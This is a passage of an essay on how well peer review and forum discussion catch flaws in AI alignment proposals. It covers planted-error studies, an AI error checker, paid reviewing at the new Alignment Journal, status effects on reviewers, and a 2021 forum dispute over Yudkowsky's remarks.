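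The averages may understate what reviewers noticed. In Times Higher Education's *Peer review not yet sunk* (2015), Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, said she had been a reviewer in a BMJ experiment of this kind. She had listed three fatal flaws, written that there were more, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. Smith replied that most reviewers still missed most errors, including some egregious ones.

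Greenhalgh's objection matters more to an author who wants to repair a proposal than to an editor deciding whether to accept it. The editor can reject the proposal after learning of three fatal flaws, just as a critic can refute a theorem with one counterexample. But the author needs the complete list. Otherwise, the author may fix only the three flaws the critic mentioned and publish a new version with the others still in it.

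### AI reviewers

Language models can now do some of this checking. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs and miscalculated figures. A second copy checks the first copy's objections and removes any it classifies as wrong. Neither copy evaluates whether a paper is new or important.

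To measure what the checker misses, the researchers took five of their own papers, made three copies of each, and inserted six errors into each copy. The checker found 60% of these 90 errors. It did best on errors in mathematics (67%) and worse on errors in the text (56%) and in cross-references (54%).

A theorem in one of the published papers stated that one way of summarising a graph never gives two different graphs the same summary. The proof assumed that if two summaries match, the graphs have the same end points with the same values at each. The checker objected that a match shows only that the two pooled collections of values are equal, not which value belongs to which point. As in the resampling error, the proof relied on a step that sounded right but did not follow.

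| Reviewers | Errors planted in each text | Average found |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ reviewers (Godlee) | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| BMJ reviewers (Schroter and colleagues) | 9 major | 2.6 to 3.0 (29–33%) |
| GPT-5 checker (Bianchi and colleagues) | 6 | 3.6 (60%) |

The reviewers in this table had different tasks, so the results don't show that GPT-5 is twice as good as a medical reviewer. The GPT-5 checker only had to list objective mistakes, and some of the planted ones were simple miscalculations or wrong citations. The BMJ reviewers were judging a whole paper, and they may have stopped early, as Greenhalgh did. The people who built the checker also chose the errors and marked its answers. On the other hand, GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models may find more.

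If you know roughly how often a reviewer misses mistakes, you can estimate how many there are in total. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per published paper. The researchers checked 316 of its flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. At that rate, about 3.9 of the 4.66 are real. If the checker finds 60% of the real mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5, and the checker misses about 2.6 of them.

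That estimate depends on real mistakes being as easy to find as planted ones. It also applies the 83% to all papers, although the hand-checked sample came only from papers where the checker had flagged something potentially serious. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor.

### What carries over to alignment?

A single competent reader usually misses most of the flaws. This was true for all four BMJ test papers, even though the journal had picked the reviewers and sent them the text. Volunteers reading an alignment proposal in their spare time probably wouldn't do much better on average, so an approving comment from one expert is weak evidence that a proposal is sound.

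The exact percentages probably do not carry over to alignment. Experimenters can only plant errors they recognise, so these trials leave out mistakes that authors, reviewers and experimenters all share. Those shared mistakes may be the most serious ones in alignment. If everyone in a discussion makes the same wrong assumption about how a powerful AI will generalise from its training, rereading the proposal will not reveal it, however carefully they do it. Medical reviewers also have long experience of how medical trials go wrong, while nobody has seen an alignment plan fail on the kind of AI it was written for.

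Answer keys are also hard to write for informal plans. Researchers disagree about whether ignoring the sharp left turn is a flaw, so an experimenter could not score a reviewer for pointing out the omission.

Written review would be easier to test on alignment theorems. Someone could give the original resampling proof to mathematicians who have not heard of the correction and count how many find the invalid step or a counterexample. The same test would work on a language model only if its training data did not include the correction.

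Forums have some advantages over journal review in finding flaws. A BMJ reviewer reads a paper once and sends a report, while readers can object to a forum post for years. They can also test it with code, and a few try to build on it, which is how Gillen and Harwood found the resampling error. But many proposals get no careful reader, so their flaws go undetected.

### How much do extra readers help?

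If one reader misses most flaws, adding more readers can help. If five readers work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 83%.

Now suppose that 40% of flaws are invisible to everyone and that each reader has a 50% chance of finding any of the others. A single reader still finds 30% of all flaws, but the chance that at least one of five readers finds a given flaw is only 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 58%.

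| Number of readers | Every flaw equally visible | 40% of flaws invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 60% |

An experiment that reports only how many errors the average reviewer found cannot distinguish these two situations, since their first rows are identical. It would have to report how often each error was missed by everybody. In the first situation, recruiting more readers of the same kind makes sense. In the second, readers beyond the fifth would add almost nothing, and it would be better to find somebody with a different background or test the proposal another way, such as by writing a program.

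Whether all flaws are equally visible also affects how reassuring it should be when reviewers report none. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a proposal has one serious flaw, and then ten people read it carefully and report nothing. If every flaw is equally visible, the chance that the flaw is there drops to about 3%. If 40% of flaws are invisible to reviewers, it drops only to 29%. Both figures assume that readers would report a flaw if they found one.

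Reviewers are not independent. Five researchers who learned the field from the same posts are likely to look in the same places, so they may find little more than two of them would. In the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest, 16 of the 29 winning entries on the center's list used the idea of helping a second AI, and the center wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The entrants were writing proposals rather than criticizing them, but critics with a similar education may converge in the same way.

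### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch are marked. This method, called *capture-recapture*, can also estimate the number of flaws in a proposal.

Say that one reviewer finds six flaws in a proposal and another finds five, and that three flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found three of the first reviewer's six, which suggests a detection rate of about half. If the second reviewer's five flaws are half of the total, there are about ten. The general formula is

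estimated total = (first reviewer's flaws × second reviewer's flaws) ÷ flaws in common = 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10.

Between them the reviewers listed eight different flaws, so about two remain unseen.

The estimate is only as good as its assumptions:

- **The reviewers worked independently.** If the second had read the first one's report, the overlap says little about how many flaws there are.
- **All flaws are about equally easy to find.** If some are obvious, both reviewers will find those, and the large overlap makes the total look too small. Flaws that are invisible to everyone do not enter the estimate at all. The proposal could have five more of them and the answer would still be ten.
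- **Every objection is correct.** If one of the unshared objections on each list is mistaken, the true sum is 5 × 4 ÷ 3, or 6.7, and the reviewers have already found nearly everything.
- **Someone can tell when two objections are the same.** With two matches instead of three, the estimate rises from 10 to 15. With four, it falls to 7.5.

The last point makes the method very rough for lists this short. It is probably more useful as a warning that flaws remain than as a measurement of how many, because two competent reviewers whose lists hardly overlap have almost certainly missed many flaws that a third could find.

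The overlap between two independent reviewers' lists of flaws can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Public comment threads are unsuitable for this because late commenters have usually read the earlier comments and do not repeat them, so the overlap is close to zero however many flaws remain. METR had Anthropic's internal review when it assessed the company's pilot sabotage report, so those two reviews were not independent either. The twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report are more promising, but many of their objections are disagreements about probabilities, and it is hard to decide when two of those count as the same flaw. An editor who wanted to use the method would have to ask two people for separate lists before either saw the other's, which would take little more effort than asking them for ordinary reviews.

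### False alarms

Reviewers also report flaws that are not there. The GPT-5 checker was wrong about 53 of the 316 mistakes it flagged in 60 papers, or a little under one per paper. If an author spends ten minutes checking each flag, that is about 53 minutes per paper, including nine on false alarms. Most authors would probably accept that in return for four or five real corrections.

When fewer proposals have serious flaws, a larger share of a reviewer's objections are wrong. Suppose a reviewer objects to 60% of proposals that have a serious flaw and 20% of those that don't. If half of all proposals have such a flaw, three out of four objections are right. If only one in ten does, three out of four objections from the same reviewer are wrong. A checker that works well on hastily written conference papers could therefore waste a lot of time on a proof that several people have already checked.

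Objections to informal plans take much longer to answer than objections to a formula. The most common false alarm about these plans is a misreading, and the author often has to explain the whole plan again to correct it. At least four researchers did this after Soares's survey misdescribed their work. Misreadings can show an author which passages are unclear, but a question would usually reveal the same thing with less effort.

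A mistaken objection does more harm in public than in a private draft, where a few messages can resolve it. In public, the author has to spend time on a reply or risk looking evasive, and some readers will see the objection but never the answer. Language models could make this worse because they let critics produce objections with almost no effort, while the author still has to deal with them.

The Alignment Research Center tried to prevent misreadings in the ELK contest by asking entrants to describe their methods precisely enough that the judges could see how to implement them. Entrants could submit a broad idea, but they had to add either one specific version or their own counterexample. They could also send a rough outline first, and the judges would try to tell them whether it might qualify or what was unclear.

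False alarms are as hard to count as missed flaws. Bianchi and colleagues could work out who was right about a disputed formula by checking it, but for an informal plan the only person to ask may be the author, who has a reason to call a real flaw a misunderstanding. Authors can also misjudge a flaw in good faith, as Wentworth and Lorell did when they first argued that the error in their proof might not be fatal.

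Frequent false alarms can also teach people to ignore true ones, as happened when Gillen took a real counterexample for another rounding error.

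## Who reviews, and which proposals get no serious reader?

The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, think many proposals never get a careful reader, in which case estimates of how many flaws a reader finds would not help with them. The organisers describe feedback on the Alignment Forum and similar venues as "extremely uneven", often with no deep expert review except for the most popular work. They give no figures and are promoting their journal as an alternative, but their description fits what happened to Harms's formula.

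### How uneven is the attention?

Comments on the Forum are public, so anyone could count them for each post. The average could hide how many posts get little response. If 100 posts receive 500 comments, the average is five, but ten popular posts might have 41 each and the other ninety only one, which may just be a thank-you. It would be more useful to count the posts with at least one comment that tests a specific step of the argument, but somebody would have to read the comments to do that.

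LessWrong's annual review, in which users vote on older posts and write assessments of them, gives some idea of where attention goes. Users nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. The organiser then asked for in-depth reviews of the ten that Alignment Forum voters had ranked highest in an early vote, expecting that people would read most of them for years and might build on them. That is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it sends more readers to posts that were already popular.

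There were also few people to ask. For each nominated post to get two reviews, each of the Forum's 50 to 100 members would have had to write about two to four, a seemingly manageable number. Many members would have had to review work outside their speciality, however, and the posts that nobody nominated would still have had no reviewer.

### Who are the readers?

People with rival research agendas wrote several of the most thorough public critiques, including Yudkowsky's of Christiano and Soares's of Wentworth. They know the subject and care whether the other plan works. But a critic who thinks the whole approach is mistaken has little reason to check whether each step follows from the one before.

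Researchers at AI companies often have the technical knowledge to check details, but some of their criticism is private. Rohin Shah said that when he was more optimistic about a paper, he gave its authors feedback directly. Publishing the feedback would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. A proposal with no public comments may therefore have had a careful reader.

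Independent researchers can read whatever interests them, but they have fewer colleagues to ask for comments on their own drafts. One wrote on LessWrong that they wanted academic collaborators, or someone to teach them how to get work accepted in machine learning, because it felt too hard to do alone.

Academics have more practice than alignment researchers at checking methods, but there is mistrust on both sides. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, report that some academics consider alignment researchers sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers consider academics slow, too impressed by credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel see substantial truth in many of these complaints. Sending alignment work to an ordinary journal may not solve the problem, because its reviewers may not know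 the alignment literature or what motivates the question.

### Do forum readers check the details?

The request for reviews of the 2021 posts started an argument about whether forum users would review them well. Shah doubted it. He thought commenters on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were not very good at engaging with the details of posts, and typical commenters did not seem to know enough machine learning to judge the details of machine learning papers. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was also pessimistic about a review process on the Forum.

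One commenter suggested dividing each review into two parts, one on whether the research is important and one on its methods and details. The commenter thought forum discussions had plenty about importance but not much about methods and details. Shah said academic reviewers put most of their effort into methods and details.

In another reply, someone who had worked on the annual review said that Shah and Shlegeris presumably thought they reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them. If so, competent reviewers existed but were busy with other things. Shah answered that he had written several technical reviews in the previous six months, though he guessed they had little value to anyone but the posts' authors.

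Shah also said that reviewers would need to be more competent than the authors to fix the problems he saw. A commenter objected that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. A less capable reviewer with a different background could then be more useful than a better one who shares the author's blind spots. Shah agreed that he had overstated his point but still did not expect reviewers to catch the problems.

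His complaint about familiar disagreements applies to much of the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky. His complaint about technical background matters most for papers with experiments. Finding the errors in the resampling proof and Harms's formula required probability theory and patience but very little knowledge of machine learning.

### Why is careful review scarce?

A good public review helps everyone who might have relied on the proposal, but most of the burden falls on the reviewer. Gillen could justify spending much of a week testing Wentworth and Lorell's work because he needed it for his own research, but anyone else would have had to put their research aside.

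Universities regard forum reviews as informal, so researchers usually get no professional credit for writing them. Criticism can also be awkward in a small field, where the author may later become the critic's colleague or employer. And if Shah is right that few people besides the author benefit from a technical review, a private message would achieve nearly as much for a tenth of the effort, although later readers would never see the objection.

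The Alignment Journal's organisers think some researchers should specialise more in reviewing, but not full-time, because they would then stop doing their own research. They suggest that reviewing take up between zero and a quarter of a researcher's working hours.

### Random reviewers, then paid ones

ILIAD, a series of conferences on alignment theory, first tried to guarantee every paper a reader by making authors review each other's papers. About 120 people attended its first conference in Berkeley in August and September 2024. The organisers randomly assigned two papers to each person who had submitted one, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They published nine papers, more than eight months after the conference. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel called the delay "silly" and wrote that it should be two months at most. They had received enough submissions and were satisfied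 with the overall quality, but found it hard to apply a consistent standard.

Larger venues have had a milder version of the same problem. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) used to assign all its reviewers at once after a yearly deadline, so assignments depended on who was available, not necessarily on who knew the topic. In October 2026 it began taking submissions all year, partly so editors could look for suitable experts for each paper.

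ILIAD's second conference, ODYSSEY, held in August 2025, offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a summary of the review discussion for readers. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so the cost including the summary was about $850 per paper.

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers responded more slowly after the conference. The early promptness is weak evidence that payment helps, because the conference deadline may have hurried reviewers. When the organisers described these results, they had not yet paid anyone or asked reviewers what they thought of the payments.

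### What would the journal pay?

The Alignment Journal proposed paying roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, or about $3,000 per paper. The organisers estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so the reviews would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost.

In their sample schedule, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices. The editor can double this for an excellent review. The reviewer also gets $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the summary. For a 20-page paper, this gives:

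| | Ordinary review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Basic payment | $500 | $500 |
| Extra for quality | – | $500 |
| Extra for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Summary | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Quality pays much better than speed on a paper of this length, but speed can pay more on any paper shorter than ten pages. The basic payment for five pages is $200, so an ordinary review submitted three weeks early earns $500, while an excellent one submitted on the deadline earns $400. A short proof can take a long time to check, so this schedule could reward haste where care matters most. The organisers offered it only as a starting point and expect to adjust it.

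If an ordinary review of the 20-page paper takes two eight-hour days, $600 comes to $37.50 an hour. That might matter to an independent researcher but would hardly tempt someone on a high salary at an AI company. Some people cannot accept payment, including most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories, and foreign graduate students on education visas. The journal plans to let reviewers donate the money to charity, which its organisers admit is a much weaker incentive.

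### The case against paying

Payment could also distort what reviewers write. An editor judging a report sees the objections in it but usually can't tell which flaws the reviewer missed. A reviewer who wants the higher rate may therefore list a dozen minor complaints instead of spending a day on the calculation needed to confirm the proposal's one fatal flaw.

The organisers also raise the concerns that reviewers might suspect editors of paying more for favourable reports, that editors might reward their friends, and that outsiders might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. ODYSSEY's policy was to pay for positive and negative reviews alike. The journal's organisers say they will change or abandon payment if it has bad effects.

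An older objection is that editors have to guess who would be interested in a paper, while a forum lets the most interested reader step forward, which Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel count among the advantages of forums. An editor looking for reviewers of the resampling theorem in August 2025 could hardly have done better than Gillen and Harwood, and nobody had to pay them. But Harms also published his formula on a forum, and 17 months passed before the right reader appeared. An editor could at least have asked somebody to check it.

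The journal tries to keep both advantages. It lists papers publicly while they are under review, and any researcher can volunteer to review them or suggest someone else, but the editor still decides who is qualified. *SciPost Physics*, an established journal, already invites any researcher to submit a report on papers under review.

### A second abstract, written by a reviewer

The summary that earns the extra payment is called a *reviewer abstract*. It appears beside the authors' abstract to help people decide whether to read the paper. ODYSSEY's instructions suggested 150 to 500 words on the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Reviewers were told to describe a deficiency explicitly instead of just calling something weak, so that readers could judge for themselves.

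One ODYSSEY paper was a mathematical model of how general abilities might arise in larger AI models. According to the authors' abstract, these abilities emerge abruptly once an AI model reaches a certain size. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, explains that nothing in the mathematical model learns. It calculates the best way to divide a fixed capacity between circuits for single tasks and circuits that use more capacity but help with every task. Saurous adds that the paper does not explain why many general circuits appear so suddenly, and that it is unclear which parameter values are realistic. A reader who saw only the authors' abstract could easily mistake the result for a finding about how real systems train.

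Authors do not have to endorse the reviewer abstract, and they can withdraw the paper if they cannot accept the wording. The organisers had worried about conflict at this stage but found very little at ODYSSEY.

A greater limitation is that only accepted papers get one. If reviewers find a fatal flaw and the editor rejects the paper, the authors can leave it unchanged on a preprint site. The tentative rules let reviewers publish their own comments but don't require it. In a forum thread, the objection would at least appear below the post.

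### What would AI do?

The Alignment Journal plans to use language models to find human reviewers. In a 2016 survey, 75% of journal editors said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to agree to review. Some matching tools rely mainly on citations to learn which topics are related. If two groups study the same problem under different names and never cite each other, such a tool may fail to connect them. A language model might recognise that they are working on the same problem. If it suggests the wrong person, the editor can ignore the suggestion.

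The journal is also developing a tool that looks for errors in new submissions before an editor sends them to reviewers. It should report only problems that an editor can confirm from a paragraph or two of the paper, such as a mistake in the mathematics. If the tool proves reliable, the journal may automatically return some papers to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism.

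Reviewers can use any language model. The journal may also buy a more specialised AI report, at about $30 per paper, but would show it to reviewers only after they had submitted their own reviews. Otherwise they might all concentrate on what the AI had noticed.

An AI reviewer can at least give every proposal some kind of reading. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, used one to review all 22,977 papers that went to full review, for less than $1 each. Survey respondents rated these reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors. Their most common complaint was that the AI was poor at judging whether a paper was new or important. These opinions don't measure how many errors the AI missed, but they suggest that AI reviewers are strongest at the detailed checking that Shah found lacking in forum comments. People may not act on an AI review, however, since only 13.8%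 of the human reviewers said it had changed their evaluation.

AI can also criticise reviews. At ICLR 2025, another AI conference, an AI system examined more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews and privately suggested improvements, such as making a vague objection more specific. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. Evaluators who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The Alignment Journal wants to try something similar, with editors checking the suggestions first.

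### The journal's first papers

The organisers announced the Alignment Journal in March 2026. By early September, it had appointed eight senior editors and seven advisers, including Christiano, and had begun inviting selected authors to submit papers. At least four of the senior editors hold university posts, which should help recruit academics. Donors are paying for the first year.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that anyone could now submit a paper. They also use a new name for reviewer abstracts, "review summaries". With submissions open, the Alignment Journal's homepage listed four papers under review and none published:

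| Subject of the paper | Reviewers found | Reviewers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| When a panel of possibly misaligned AIs can safely approve another AI's actions | 0 | 2 |
| When pursuing an imperfect version of human values leads to catastrophe | 0 | 2 |
| Whether capable agents must contain a model of their surroundings | 1 | 2 |
| The limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI | 2 | 3 |

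The journal had filled three of nine reviewer places, which shows that money, a well-known board and a public invitation do not produce reviewers immediately. This is weak evidence about whether the journal's approach works, because the homepage does not show how long each paper had been waiting.

### Which proposals would still have no reader?

The journal invites submissions of theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". It also accepts submissions of counterexamples, refutations of published results and failed attempts at formalisation, if the author can explain the failure. This could give critics some of the credit they now lack. Gillen and Harwood's counterexample and Harms's account of his broken formula both fit this description, though they would still have to pass review.

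Unfinished plans are less likely to reach a reviewer. Editors will usually reject position papers and research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution without sending them to review. They also require, with some exceptions, a version on a recognised preprint site, so anyone who has only written a forum post would first have to turn it into a paper. That extra work is an obstacle for the independent researchers who have the fewest colleagues to ask for help.

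One reader, who believed most of the important questions in alignment were philosophical, asked whether the journal would consider very speculative philosophy. An organiser called the journal's scope a big question and suggested that someone list papers as examples of what it should include. For the ODYSSEY proceedings, Jess Riedel, now one of the journal's managing editors, had preferred an imperfect review of a worthwhile paper to none. He thought reviewers could use their abstract to tell readers how unsure they were.

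## Do status and tone affect what gets corrected?

A flaw can survive review because of who wrote the proposal, who noticed the flaw or how they pointed it out. A famous author may attract more readers, but those readers may be gentler in their criticism. An author may answer a senior researcher's objection and ignore the same objection from a newcomer. Harsh criticism may get an answer that polite criticism would not, or it may push an author to defend a claim that the author would otherwise have fixed.

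### The same paper under two names

Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher, wrote a paper together. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to *Pandora's Box*. They and four colleagues arranged for reviewers at a finance journal to see the paper with only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither.

Their conference abstract, *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, describes how the team randomly divided 3,299 reviewers into five groups. Some invitations named an author and others did not, which showed whether a name made people more willing to review. The team compared verdicts across three groups whose invitations named nobody. These reviewers saw a name only on the manuscript, if at all, so it could not have influenced who agreed to take part. Each of these groups submitted between 101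 and 110 reports.

The rejection rates come from the published paper by Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), *Nobel and novice*.

| Name shown | Agreed to review, of those who answered the invitation | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 38.5% | 23% |
| None | 30.7% | 48% |
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65% |

Smith's name brought in about a third more reviewers than Inoua's, but reviewers who saw it were much less likely to recommend rejection. At these rates, Smith would get about 9 recommendations to reject for every 100 researchers who answer the invitation, and Inoua would get about 19. This estimate assumes that everyone who agrees to review sends a report, and that people attracted by a name judge the paper as the other reviewers did.

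Everyone read the same paper, so the difference in verdicts must come from the name. The experiment cannot show which group was closest to the truth, and it covers one paper in one field. The verdicts were also recommendations, not lists of flaws. In Godlee's trial at the BMJ, hiding the authors' names made no significant difference to how many planted weaknesses reviewers found. That trial did not compare a famous author with an unknown one, but together the two results suggest a name may affect how reviewers judge a flaw more than whether they notice it. On a forum, readers might notice a gap in a well-known researcher's argument and assume the researcher has an answer.

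Observational data also suggest that unfamiliar authors do worse when reviewers know who they are. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference contributed a smaller share of the articles under single-blind review, in which reviewers know the authors' names, than under double-blind review, which hides them. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the conference's size, age and reputation. This correlation may not be causal, because conferences choose their own rules, and those that choose double-blind review may welcome newcomers in other ways.

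Letting authors decide whether to hide their names may not stop status from affecting reviews. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examines 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals, whose publisher had begun to encourage anonymity without requiring it. First authors with more citations were less likely to hide their names. If reviewers know this, they may take a missing name as a sign that the author is not famous.

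Mad in America's *Peer Review Unfairly Favors Famous Names, Study Finds* quotes two alternatives that Huber and colleagues thought worth exploring: open discussion between authors, reviewers and editors, and reviews that help improve the paper without recommending acceptance or rejection. Alignment forums already work roughly like this, but readers there normally see who wrote a post before they read it.

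### Whose objections get answered?

On LessWrong, votes from established users count for more, so those users have more influence over which comments appear near the top of a thread. An author may also reply sooner to a critic whose name they recognise.

A difference in how often authors reply to users with high and low karma would not show that status was the cause, since some users have high karma because they write good objections. A better test would hide commenters' names and scores from a random half of authors for the first week after each author posts. Researchers could then compare which objections the two groups answered and which led to changes in the text.

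Individual disputes are hard to interpret without a test like this. One from November 2021 involved both status and tone, and several participants publicly changed their positions.

### The dispute over the "vast desert"

In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of invited researchers in a chat room. The transcript appeared that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. One invitee asked how he felt about the AI safety community, and he answered, "Very grim." He thought almost everyone was avoiding the hard problems, partly because people prefer projects they know will produce a publishable paper.

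Yudkowsky made a few exceptions. He thought Christiano was one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas, but that those ideas were all wrong. He thought Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get too little done too late. He also credited Stuart Armstrong and several people connected with MIRI with useful work. He saw the rest as "a vast desert" of work that seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

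Adam Shimi, who had helped start the project to review Alignment Forum posts, wrote a long, self-described rant in the comments under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He said that there was a taboo on criticising Yudkowsky and MIRI too hard, and that he could break it only when he was annoyed enough. He objected that Yudkowsky dismissed nearly everyone's work without giving the details that would help them improve it. He added that readers took these dismissals seriously even though MIRI's own research was only indirectly related to alignment.

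Shimi was defending *prosaic alignment*, which tries to align advanced AI built with roughly today's methods. He worried that newcomers would conclude that nobody was doing valuable work, or that they had to master advanced mathematics before contributing. He had mentored three people who believed they needed the mathematics first.

Ben Pace, another commenter, asked Shimi to make a positive case for how work on prosaic alignment would lead to success. Shimi thought this was a double standard. He replied that posts about prosaic methods usually explain how the methods might help, so the pessimists should have to show that none of them would. But he named five lines of research he found promising.

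Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed out that Yudkowsky liked much of this list. Yudkowsky had asked him to promote a post by Wentworth on one of the five. Christiano and Armstrong, who were behind two others, were among the exceptions in the chat. Hubinger, who was behind a fourth, worked at MIRI. So they mostly agreed about which research was best but disagreed about whether even the best was close to good enough.

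Pace also described the sort of answer he wanted. Someone might say, for example, that they were 80% confident the field was adequate to the problem because researchers would probably learn within five years how training produces models with goals of their own. Shimi didn't give such an estimate, but he said the exchange had made him think about what success would look like, whereas before he had only asked whether researchers were making progress. On 16 November another forum post, *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, linked to the transcript.

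### What the participants took back

Shimi wrote that Yudkowsky had accused everyone in alignment, except about three people, of faking it. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had described how the *work* seemed to him and had not said that the people were pretending. Shimi later agreed that he had misread the remark, and now took it to mean that researchers were sincerely trying to align AI but were not getting close.

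Bensinger also rejected Shimi's claim that MIRI had contempt for experiments, since MIRI had spent about four years mainly on experimental work. Another commenter told him he was misjudging how MIRI looked from outside. Most of its public research concerned decision theory and logic, and outsiders knew almost nothing about its private projects. Bensinger then accepted that Shimi had exaggerated less than he first thought, and apologised for jumping to conclusions. He agreed that it was mostly MIRI's job to explain its views.

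In the argument about experiments, one participant predicted that MIRI researchers would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than the participant did, and offered to bet on it. Bensinger expected the same. The participant gave the example of whether larger models handle data unlike their training data better or worse. The participant had expected worse and been wrong, and so thought they had learned something from the answer.

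Yudkowsky replied that neither answer would have told him anything important, because he already expected AGI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment. He was more interested in a Redwood Research project to train a model on a concept of nonviolence, because researchers could test the concept in unfamiliar situations and find out what the model had really learned. This explanation was much more useful to an author than "mostly fake", because it distinguished an experiment that would interest Yudkowsky from one that would not.

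Shimi apologized for his comments, calling them "needlessly aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable", and edited the first one to direct readers to the apology. He credited Richard Ngo with persuading him to write it. He also added a note to his three angriest comments, asking readers to put "I feel like..." before his judgements. He said the underlying issues still mattered to him, but others had discussed them better. A later commenter regretted the apology, calling it "an unhealthy obeisance". The commenter thought that Yudkowsky often wrote in ways that lowered the standing of people who disagreed with him, and that frustration was a reasonable response.

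It is unclear whether status affected the outcome. Shimi, the critic, apologised at length while the famous researcher's remark stayed as it was, but Shimi had made a mistake that anyone could check against the transcript, and Bensinger apologised too. The effect of Shimi's tone is also unclear. His comment drew detailed replies, including some from Yudkowsky, but many of them dealt with his wording. A calmer comment, which Shimi doubted he could have written, might have brought the discussion to the question about experiments sooner, or it might have attracted no attention.

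The thread also shows why votes are a poor guide to whether an objection is right. Shimi took the upvotes and private messages of support as a sign he was right to air his frustration. Bensinger replied that some supporters might share his frustration and others might believe the false claims. LessWrong's separate agreement vote only partly solves this, because a single score for a comment with a dozen claims does not show which claims readers accept.

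Another objection did change the transcript. Andrew Critch reminded Yudkowsky that gloom about cooperation between AI developers can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible will not try it. Yudkowsky added a preface that makes this point and says that some leading developers would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world. This objection was easy to accept, though, since he could add a paragraph without giving up any of his main claims.

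### How do authors judge criticism of their own work?

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, collected ratings of 9,870 reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. On a seven-point scale, authors gave an average of 4.65 to reviews that recommended accepting their paper and 3.24 to reviews that recommended rejecting it.

Reviews that recommend rejection might be worse, so the researchers matched 418 pairs of reviews that people other than the author had rated similarly. Authors still preferred the favourable ones. This part of the study is observational because nobody assigned the recommendations at random. Authors know their papers best, so they may spot mistakes in a negative review that others miss. But many probably just disliked being told that their work should be rejected.

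If alignment researchers react the same way, they will undervalue the objections they most need to hear. An author who thinks an objection is poor is unlikely to change the text because of it. This could happen even if the critic isn't rude, since bad news alone may be enough to make the author think less of the objection.

In the same study, the researchers tested whether a review's length affected its rating. They took ten reviews of 200 to 300 words and padded them to between 600 and 850 words without adding new information, by repeating the reviewing instructions and copying the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 reviewers to rate either a short version or a padded one. The padded reviews received an average rating of 4.29, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

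So a critic who posts a two-line counterexample may look less thorough than one who takes a page to express a vague doubt. Length could also explain part of the preference for the AI reviews at AAAI-26, or the revised reviews at ICLR 2025, if they were longer than the reviews people compared them with.

Goldberg and colleagues did not vary the tone of the reviews. To test tone, an experimenter could write harsh and mild versions of the same correct objection, send each to a random half of a group of authors, and count how many in each half changed their text. Counting changes would be better than asking authors to rate the objections, since their ratings may depend on how much they like the verdict.

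### Is it better to be blunt?

Bluntness can save time. In the September chat, Steve Omohundro proposed running an AI system only with a mathematical proof that its behaviour would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked what kind of theorem this would be and added, "What the heck would it say?" He and an anonymous invitee then objected that existing proofs about a program's arithmetic don't establish anything about what the AI is trying to do in the world.

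Omohundro answered with the example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises. To prove it never leaves, engineers would need a formal description of its location and the boundary of the premises. He also admitted that he was not sure how to constrain an AI's use of language. After two rounds, a vague proposal had an example and a known gap. Politer questions could have done the same, but only if they were as direct about what was missing.

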